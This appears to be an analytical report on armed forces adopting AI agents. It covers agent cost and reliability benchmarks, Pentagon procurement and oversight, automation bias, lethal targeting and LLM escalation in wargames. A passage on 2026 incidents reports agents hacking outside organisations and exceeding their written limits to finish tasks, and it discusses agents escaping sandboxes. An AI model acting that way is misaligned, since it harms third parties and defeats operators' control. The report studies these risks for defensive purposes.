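A cheap drone is a bargain only if enough of its flights succeed, and the same is true of an agent. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in mid-2026 that allowed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. It succeeded on 15.8% of them. If it had spent the whole allowance every time, each success would have cost

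150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

The professionals had charged $633 on average. Fable 5 often stayed under the limit, so its real cost was lower, but someone also had to check about six pieces of work to find a good one. Agents therefore save the most money where checking is easy.

An agent's work is often hard to check. One project in the index asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a judge could see only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. Ukraine's method of fielding drones quickly and fixing them when they fail works because everyone can see the failures. An army that did the same with agents, and let other agents mark the results, would overestimate how well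 its agents work.

Ukrainian engineers can also change a drone's radio themselves. A brigade can rewrite an AI agent's instructions and limit its tools, but usually only the supplier can retrain the model, unless anyone may download and modify it. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two most capable models and later restored it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about cybersecurity and biology now go to weaker models, although security teams can apply for fuller access. This precaution is sensible for a public product, but a network defender would ask many of those questions. A model on the Pentagon's own network may be harder for its supplier to switch off or restrict, but officials then have to approve and install each new version.

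The Pentagon has spread its risk somewhat by not relying on one supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). But staff who have built their agents around one model would still have to retest them if they switched to another.

### Thirteen months

Defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article from the US Army War College. The Pentagon's budget cycle alone begins more than two years before the money is spent. AI agents can improve a lot in that time. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November 2026, the best agent succeeded on 41.3%, but officials who had started planning in October 2025 were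 still almost a year away from having the new money to spend.

Armies that bought drones risked receiving equipment that was already obsolete. This is less of a danger for an army that rents access to a model, because the supplier replaces the model. But the work around the model, such as safety tests, training courses and rules about who checks what, still goes out of date. Staff who were taught in 2025 which mistakes to expect would now look for the wrong ones, and a test of last spring's model is weak evidence of how this autumn's will behave.

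The index is a poor guide to how much of a headquarters' work agents could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean agents could do whole jobs. A logistics officer also has to find out what the commander really wants and which unit's figures are wrong, which a brief does not include. But the speed of the change is a problem for buyers whatever the exact level.

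### What the theories of adoption expect

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory suggests that armed forces will use AI agents widely before they reorganise work around them. Access to agents is cheap, partly because AI companies have offered American government agencies deep discounts, but reorganising work is hard.

So far it has. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had reached 1.5 million users by June 2026. Constantin calls them daily users, but the figure is three times the Pentagon's September estimate of near-daily users. Harper reports that in September the Pentagon's AI chief was still looking at how to map the work that agents would do. A year after the portal opened, officials were still developing "very basic" compulsory AI training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham,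 2026).

This supports the theory only weakly, because most office software probably spreads the same way. A harder test will be whether any unit changes its structure.

Rosen's emphasis on careers is a reason to doubt that many will, since the Pentagon has struggled even to list its AI specialists. It planned to assign codes to their jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. GAO had no update as of September 2025. Careers matter little for using agents to write reports faster, which any officer can do. They matter much more for an officer who thinks agents would let a headquarters run with half its staff, because those staff posts help other officers get promoted.

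Each service's identity will probably lead it to favour agents that make its existing forces look better. An air force will welcome software that finds more targets for its aircraft, and will be slower to pay for analysis suggesting it needs fewer aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the Pentagon's strategy documents call for AI to support personnel rather than replace them. That position reassures people whose help the Pentagon needs, but it also discourages larger changes.

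The services also control most of the money. The Pentagon's AI office, formerly called CDAO, says it now belongs to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch. The Washington Times (2026) reported that GAO found this branch cannot certify the services' budgets or direct their investments. The AI office can open a portal to everyone, but it would need the Army's agreement to redesign Army brigades.

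Purchasing rules have slowed the adoption of agents much less than that of drones. Nobody had to write a detailed requirement and wait nine years. In some cases, companies brought AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Security checks still take time. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That two-month delay is much shorter than the quadcopter's, though the rules and checks will probably be stricter for agents on secret networks and in weapons.

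### The example of electricity

Drones are a fairly narrow technology, so their history may be a bad guide to AI agents. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity instead. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect. Some recent evidence suggests that AI progress is this broad. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI on text-based tasks. The paper found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks instead of leaping ahead on a few.

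Ding and Dafoe expect the military effects of such a technology to be broad and slow. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions, once each machine had its own motor and owners had rearranged the factory. An officer who uses an agent to write the same weekly report for the same meeting is, like the early factory owners, using a new technology without reorganizing the work around it.

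Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought orders from shore would undermine their authority at sea. Many forecasters expected electric rays that could kill at a distance, but the most important early uses of electricity were in communications. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, the US Navy's leading enthusiast for electricity, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

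If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, but the first serious effects seem likely to come sooner. Electricity needed generators and wiring, whereas a portal gave three million people access to AI within months. Agents may also do some of the conversion work themselves, for example by writing the software that connects old databases. The delay also looks shorter if one counts partial adoption. The Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide radio network by 1914, only 14 years after it first equipped ships with radio. A single historical case cannot settle the timetable, but the argument that armed forces must reorganize to benefit fully from AI, as factories did with electricity, is convincing, and nothing in the Pentagon's experience so far contradicts it.

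In 2018 Horowitz suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak forces. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that a force needs a large civilian industry to draw on, and they cite Russia before the First World War as evidence. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904 but had few electrical engineers and imported key components. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to Russian messages and marching orders. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists.

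On this view, Ukraine's success with drones built by volunteers and small companies does not mean that a poor country could use agents equally well throughout its forces. The comparison with submarines is a clever check, but Britain was also richer and better organised in many ways, and comparing one other technology cannot rule these out as explanations.

### Does scarcity help?

Ruzic argues nearly the opposite, that constraints push armed forces towards weapons that are cheap, quick to field and tested in battle. He contrasts a Western model that prioritises compliance, a Russian model based on lessons from combat and a Chinese model that combines advanced industry with fast decisions. He treats Ukraine as a wartime exception that others cannot copy in full.

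His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Its makers have relied on smuggled Western parts and, he reports, respond to operators' complaints within weeks. By mid-2024 open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7%, but even at 20%, and at $35,000 per munition, each hit would cost $175,000, against targets that often cost millions.

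The inference from the Lancet to military AI in general is much less secure. A crew soon learns whether a munition has hit a gun, but Ruzic has no comparable evidence about agents that plan, search or write. He also concedes that he infers the Chinese model from exercises and published doctrine because outsiders cannot see how the institutions work. Scarcity also did not help the Russians at Tannenberg. Ruzic accounts for such cases by distinguishing a shortage of inputs, which can do harm, from pressure to field things quickly and cheaply, which helps. Russia has had both since 2022, so it is hard to tell in advance which will have the greater effect.

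His best proposal does apply to AI agents. He wants programme managers to report the cost of each confirmed effect alongside technical performance. For an agent, that would be the cost of each piece of work that somebody used, including the hours spent checking it and any discarded attempts. Limited computing power might encourage such reporting, because a headquarters with a fixed allowance would have to choose which tasks to use it for.

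### Buying agents too fast

The Pentagon neglected cheap drones, but it could easily make the opposite mistake with agents and buy ones that go unused. It has bought unwanted equipment before, such as the Army's augmented-reality headsets. The waste would be harder to see with agents because they take up no storage space.

Some of these conditions already exist. Officials told GAO that they struggled to find technical experts to judge companies' proposals and to understand the costs of AI. The Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases, though it agreed to adopt one. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

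Still, wide access was a reasonable way to start. Staff will find uses that no requirements officer would have thought of, and the Pentagon should have given quadcopters a cheap trial like this in 2016. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of users as the result of the trial. To find out whether agents improve the work, the Pentagon could give them to half of a group of similar offices and compare how quickly and accurately the two halves work. The comparison would have to be short enough to finish before the model changed.

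### Six predictions

The percentages are rough judgements.

1. By the end of 2028, no American service will have cut the staff of most of its brigades' headquarters, or their equivalents, by a quarter because of agents (85%). Adoption-capacity theory, Rosen and the history of electricity all suggest that reorganisation will be slow. Staffing tables showing such cuts would refute this.

2. Network defence will be the first combat-related job in which agents routinely do most of the work (70%). The work already happens on computers, many failures show up quickly, and attackers give the defenders a reason to improve. The prediction fails if an operational headquarters first hands most of its planning or targeting analysis to agents.

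3. Through 2028, new models will usually take more than three months to get from public release to the Pentagon's secret networks (65%). Security approval is the purchasing filter that has survived best. New versions from an approved supplier should pass faster than the first one did, which is why the confidence is not higher. If most major releases arrive within three months, the prediction is wrong.

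4. Most units that redesign their routines around agents before 2028 will have largely gone back to the old ones by 2030 (55%). Rosen's theory implies that a change without a career path depends on whoever is in command, and American commanders move on every few years. The Army's drone battalion lost its special mission after a short time. On the other hand, people rarely give up software that saves them work. A review that found most of the new routines still in use would count against Rosen here.

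5. In 2030 the American forces will use agents for more kinds of work than any force without a large AI industry behind it (70%). Here the theories disagree. Ding and Dafoe would expect this result because adapting a model to hundreds of jobs takes many engineers. Ruzic's argument favours forces under pressure, and Horowitz's favours young or flexible ones. Ukraine may well lead in a few uses close to the front, but if it also used agents routinely across a wider range of staff work than the United States, Ding and Dafoe would be wrong about the advantage of a large industry.

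6. By the end of 2028, GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general will report that the department spent heavily on agents without being able to show what they achieved (85%). Access is easy to buy, success is hard to measure, and officials already boast about user numbers. The prediction fails if no such report appears, or if the auditors find that the department routinely measured results before it bought more.

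## How AI agents could weaken the forces that adopt them

An armed force could fight worse after adopting AI agents, especially if it gives up people and skills before it knows how well the agents work. Scholars have tested theories of who adopts new weapons almost entirely on changes that succeeded, so the theories are of little use for judging this danger. Rosen searched for harmful innovations in the American military and reported finding no clear case.

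### Giving up old skills

*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) argues that innovation is most likely to do harm when a force's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink. Its leaders cannot do everything the government asks with their usual methods, so they gamble on a new one that promises more for less. They interpret unclear trial results as favorable and dismiss critics. To pay for the new method, they cut the old ones before anyone knows whether it works. The new method then disappoints in war, and the force has to relearn the old ones while fighting.

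Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. The empire had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, while the army had shrunk from 3.5 million men at the end of the First World War to 350,000 about two years later. Tank enthusiasts proposed to make up for the lack of soldiers with formations almost entirely of tanks, which would need little infantry or artillery and could supposedly handle a European war, a colonial revolt or a riot.

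The army's own exercises gave it reasons for doubt. In 1927 an infantry division marched overnight and beat the experimental mechanised force to the hill both were trying to take. In 1934 a mobile force had three days to break through to the enemy's rear, and lost when its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The tank corps blamed the commander. The last armoured division designed before the war had one infantry battalion, whereas four later became standard.

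At the start of almost every battle in North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942, the British had more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Germans, but they often did badly. Their tank brigades expected to fight with very little help from other troops, while the Germans had trained tanks, infantry and gunners to work together. Tuck, who teaches strategy at King's College London, accepts Kuo's reading and adds that the number of changes a force makes is a poor guide to the quality of those changes.

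This is only one case, and Germany had other advantages, including better anti-tank guns and a government that spent heavily on rearmament. Kuo does not treat the German comparison as a direct test of his theory. But the British example shows that an army can innovate energetically, collect evidence against its own idea and go ahead with it anyway.

The Pentagon's position today partly matches Kuo's description. It has fought Iran while preparing for a possible war with China, and in 2025 it eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts, roughly a tenth of the total. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that it had not assessed the effects of those cuts. AI seems to offer a way to do the work of the people who are gone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment* that an American corps using the Maven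 targeting system needed only 20 people to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Budget officials who see those figures will want to cut the posts that AI appears to make unnecessary.

But the Pentagon's budget has been growing, so it can afford to keep its old methods while it tries out agents. Kuo expects healthier innovation when a force faces either growing commitments or shrinking resources, but not both.

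Staff can also lose skills even if the force cuts no posts. A captain who works out by hand how much fuel a brigade needs learns which units exaggerate their needs and which roads flood. If an agent does the calculations for five years, a captain can become a major who supervises fuel plans without ever having made one. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, warns of this shift from analysing problems to supervising outputs and calls the main risk "intellectual dependency".

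The major would need those skills to plan if an enemy cut the link to the data centre, and to notice when the agent's plan was wrong. The loss would be harder to see than in the British case, because a general can count infantry battalions but has no list of officers who can still plan a road move. A force could detect the loss by running part of each exercise without agents and comparing the staff's speed and mistakes with those of earlier years. The comparison would cost little, but it has to start before the skills have gone.

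### Testing software that keeps changing

Weapons testers usually work on a finished design. A unit uses the weapon in realistic conditions, testers report how it performed, and officials decide whether to buy more. One good trial can cover years of production because the thousandth missile is nearly identical to the one the unit fired. An AI agent, however, can change whenever its supplier releases a new model. Even with the same model, it may behave differently after someone rewrites its instructions or connects it to another database.

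The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology on a nine-step scale of "technology readiness levels", from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype working in realistic conditions, and still fail when it encounters conditions unlike its training data. For example, a target recogniser might work well in clear weather but badly in fog.

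Testing each version thoroughly takes a lot of work. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that an agent makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent tasks would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

So the testers need about 3,000 tasks without a single dangerous mistake. If a person takes 20 minutes to check each one, the checking takes 1,000 hours, or about a month for six people. If the supplier changes the model every month, it will have replaced each version by the time the testers approve it. Software can check some of the answers, but it may be too lenient, as the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index trial was. The result also holds only for tasks like those in the test, so success on 3,000 peacetime questions is little evidence of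 how the agent will perform when an enemy is trying to fool it.

Browne and Bailey would add five checks to the readiness scale, and a system would have to pass all of them:

- Alignment: it stays within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement, even in unfamiliar situations.
- Justified confidence: test results, including results under stress, support the trust that users place in it.
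- Governance: somebody controls the versions, monitors the system after fielding and can switch it off.
- Data readiness: the data used for training and testing resemble the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: operators know what it does badly and when to overrule it.

Governance matters most for software that changes monthly, because it is the check that continues after purchase. Alignment is the hardest check to apply. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance is probably impossible and that somebody has to decide how much is enough. They wrote the framework for narrow systems, such as target recognisers and route planners, and do not say what counts as passing. The framework is a good list of questions, but they offer no evidence that doing well on it predicts better performance in the field.

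Meanwhile, the United States has less capacity for independent testing than it had at the start of 2025. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the Pentagon's test office, which is independent of the services and the programmes that want to buy each weapon. A year later GAO found that, because of the cuts, weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Crews can often work around a fault they know about, so the lack of documentation may do as much harm as the faults.

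The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Officials say the cuts to the testing office save money, while critics expect expensive mistakes. The critics have the better case on AI agents, because users easily miss an agent's mistakes.

### Three people and 378 uses

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan with 64 lines of effort for putting them into practice in 2022. It calls this approach "Responsible AI". The Pentagon's AI office writes the guidance, and the services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined their progress.

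By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and the AI office had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI. The services do most of the work on responsible AI, but they wanted more help than they got. The council where they discuss problems with this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO that other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, had taken precedence. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

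GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that respondents for four projects said none of the requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common these gaps are among all 378 projects. The 378 also cannot include a separate entry for each of the half a million agents staff have built on GenAI.mil.

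GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's duties, decide how often it meets and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that the Pentagon has not always carried out the recommendations it agreed to.

The meaning of "responsible" AI has also changed. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI calls for models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. Removing those restrictions does not show that a model is reliable, and showing this was a main purpose of the original policy.

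### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A person may act on bad advice, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the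 adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least experience were slightly reluctant to rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Few of the 9,000 participants knew much, and only 25 answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly. A force that gives its staff an agent and an hour of training could therefore leave them knowing just enough to rely on it too much.

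In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier study who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those rates include the rounds in which the advice was right, about half the total, when nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

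This is encouraging because it suggests that officers need not be as easily misled as other people their age. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% otherwise), whereas this belief made little difference to the public. But relying on claims about testing helps only if those claims are accurate, which is another reason to worry about cuts to independent testing.

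Training is only one possible explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, close to chance, so the public had more reason to take advice. The difference in how the groups responded to advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but each person's score came from only five pictures, which is a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, and ChatGPT was released in between. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none had yet served as an officer.

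The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine types of round involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice.

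Judging a picture with two possible answers is also an easier test than judging the output of an AI agent, which can write a fluent page of reasons. Researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). In February, a Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

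More accurate agents may not reduce the number of errors that officers miss. A review by the health researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people follow more wrong advice from a machine that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its reports and officers catch four out of five, so they miss errors in 2% of reports. If the next version makes an error in only 2.5% of reports, but officers trust it more and catch just one in five, they still miss errors in 2% of reports. The remaining errors may also be the most plausible ones.

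None of these experiments measured what people miss when a machine does not alert them. War on the Rocks described a training exercise in which an AI system monitored video from a hotel. A man left by a side exit with his head lowered, in a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera lower. Another sensor later suggested that he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst would have had no reason to look without the other sensor, and he might not have known what to look for if he had not practised watching footage.

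### Agents that attacked real systems

The agents at leading AI companies that hacked outside organisations in 2026 are a limited warning to armed forces. Their conduct is weak evidence of how often an agent that drafts fuel plans would do anything similar. It also does not show that agents are hostile to their users, because an agent might break into a system simply to finish its task.

The incidents matter most for cyber units, which want agents that are good at breaking into computer systems. An agent may exceed the limits in its written instructions when doing so would help with its task. Armed forces, unlike most software companies, also practise on the same systems they fight with, so an agent may mistake an operation for an exercise, or the reverse. An agent that mistakes a live network for a training range could damage a hospital, or it could damage another country's systems, which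 might start a crisis.

Commanders therefore need limits that the agent cannot get around by persuasion or hacking, such as a physically separate network, passwords that expire and activity logs that it cannot edit. Army Cyber Command's practice of starting agents in a sandbox is sound, but a sandbox protects outsiders only if somebody keeps checking that agents cannot escape it.

### Lethal decisions

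Davidovic argues that headquarters should not use agents based on language models to combine battlefield data or manage a battle when lives depend on the result. She accepts that other military uses may be compatible with human control. Her argument starts from the qualities that make such agents attractive: they take the initiative, interpret unclear evidence, break a goal into smaller ones and remember what worked.

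Each of these takes over a judgement that a person used to make. The agent decides which sensor to point at a convoy and when it has seen enough, and therefore when to ask a human. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides whether the difference matters. If a commander tells it to keep control of the air over a sector, it works out the steps and reorders them as conditions change. By the time it recommends a target, it has already made most of the judgements that identified it as a target. The commander can still reject the recommendation, but has little independent basis for doing so. International proposals on autonomous weapons call for human judgement over the use of force, and Davidovic concludes that these agents cannot meet that standard now or in the foreseeable future.

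Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers to decide which reports they see, but they can question those officers and remove any who are careless. Officers in different headquarters also tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of the same model could all be fooled by the same decoy at once.

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible errors too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Delay can also kill. In Davidovic's own example of a hostage in one of several trucks, a staff that takes an hour to compare the camera footage may lose the hostage.

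The reply is right to compare agents with real people, who get tired and frightened, but it does not fully answer Davidovic. Her case applies even to a very accurate agent, because the commander would still be approving decisions that somebody else had in effect made. People who value human judgement mainly because it prevents wrongful deaths should be willing to give it up once a machine prevents more of them, but not if they think a person must be answerable for each killing.

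How much delay matters also depends on the decision. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but navies have long used automatic guns for that, which follow fixed rules and need no language model. Planners who intend to bomb a building usually have hours or days, enough for someone to look at the original evidence. The argument about delay is strongest between these cases, when a rocket launcher is about to fire or a hostage is on the move. An agent could then do the searching, and a person could open the images it relied on before anyone shoots. This check would take minutes and would not reveal what the agent had left out, so somebody would also have to go through a sample of the discarded reports afterwards.

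Armed forces could test whether agents would kill fewer people by mistake without risking anyone. They could give agents and experienced staffs the same intelligence from past strikes that investigators have since examined, and count how many civilians each would have put on the target list. Until somebody does that, it remains unproven whether agents would lead to fewer deaths or more.

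## Whether AI agents make crises between states more dangerous

AI agents could make a crisis between states more dangerous by acting before people can check them, by advising leaders to escalate, or by making rivals misjudge each other's strength. Researchers have tested only the second danger in any depth. In simulated crises, language models often generate threats to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that real officials would follow such advice. There is also some contrary evidence, since officers in wargames retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose an aircrew.

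### Acting too fast to check

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 run to 43 hours. During the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts that this nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences. Kennedy had time to wait, but an automatic system with orders to return fire could have struck within minutes.

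*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical modern version, in which an autonomous border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the other side's patrol worked the same way, the two could exchange fire several times before either government heard about it. None of this requires exotic technology.

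Faster analysis, by contrast, can give leaders more time. Suppose a president has six hours to answer an ultimatum. If agents cut the staff's work from two hours to ten minutes, the president has almost two more hours to think. That benefit disappears if officers treat a quick recommendation as a reason to act quickly. The danger therefore depends mainly on what agents are allowed to do without human approval. An agent that shuts an intruder out of the network it defends is unlikely to start a crisis, but one that attacks the computer the intruder seems to be using might.

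### Advice that leans towards escalation

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when there was no initial incident. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

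Simple instructions can reduce this tendency. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. When they told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%.

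They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That is a lot to infer from one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well too. But the result does show that escalation in such games is partly due to how researchers set them up.

Instructions can also make a model escalate more. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities. One of these was to avoid escalation, but the first was to protect American service members, which may explain the increase.

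The models in that experiment behaved somewhat like the experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets. The models were poor at imitating particular people. Their choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths, so a staff should not rely on such a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

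Payne's games produced the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced what they intended to do, which could be a lie. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. When one player used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

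All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly made some moves more aggressive to represent accidents and unauthorised actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only in open-ended crises would therefore have made it look much safer.

The design of the games encouraged some of this aggression. In the briefings, Payne described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and in some he told a player that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also had a winner. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the scenarios. The models also played leaders, whereas armed forces are more likely to use them as advisers.

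Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training texts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

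A later and larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. The models chose from a short list of options. In the escalation scenarios, they recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

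The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a certain question. If ten officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). An earlier benchmark from Jensen's group, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found models more likely to recommend escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The results need not conflict, because the earlier study covered foreign policy in general. Jensen and colleagues also warn against calling such differences bias, since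 some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

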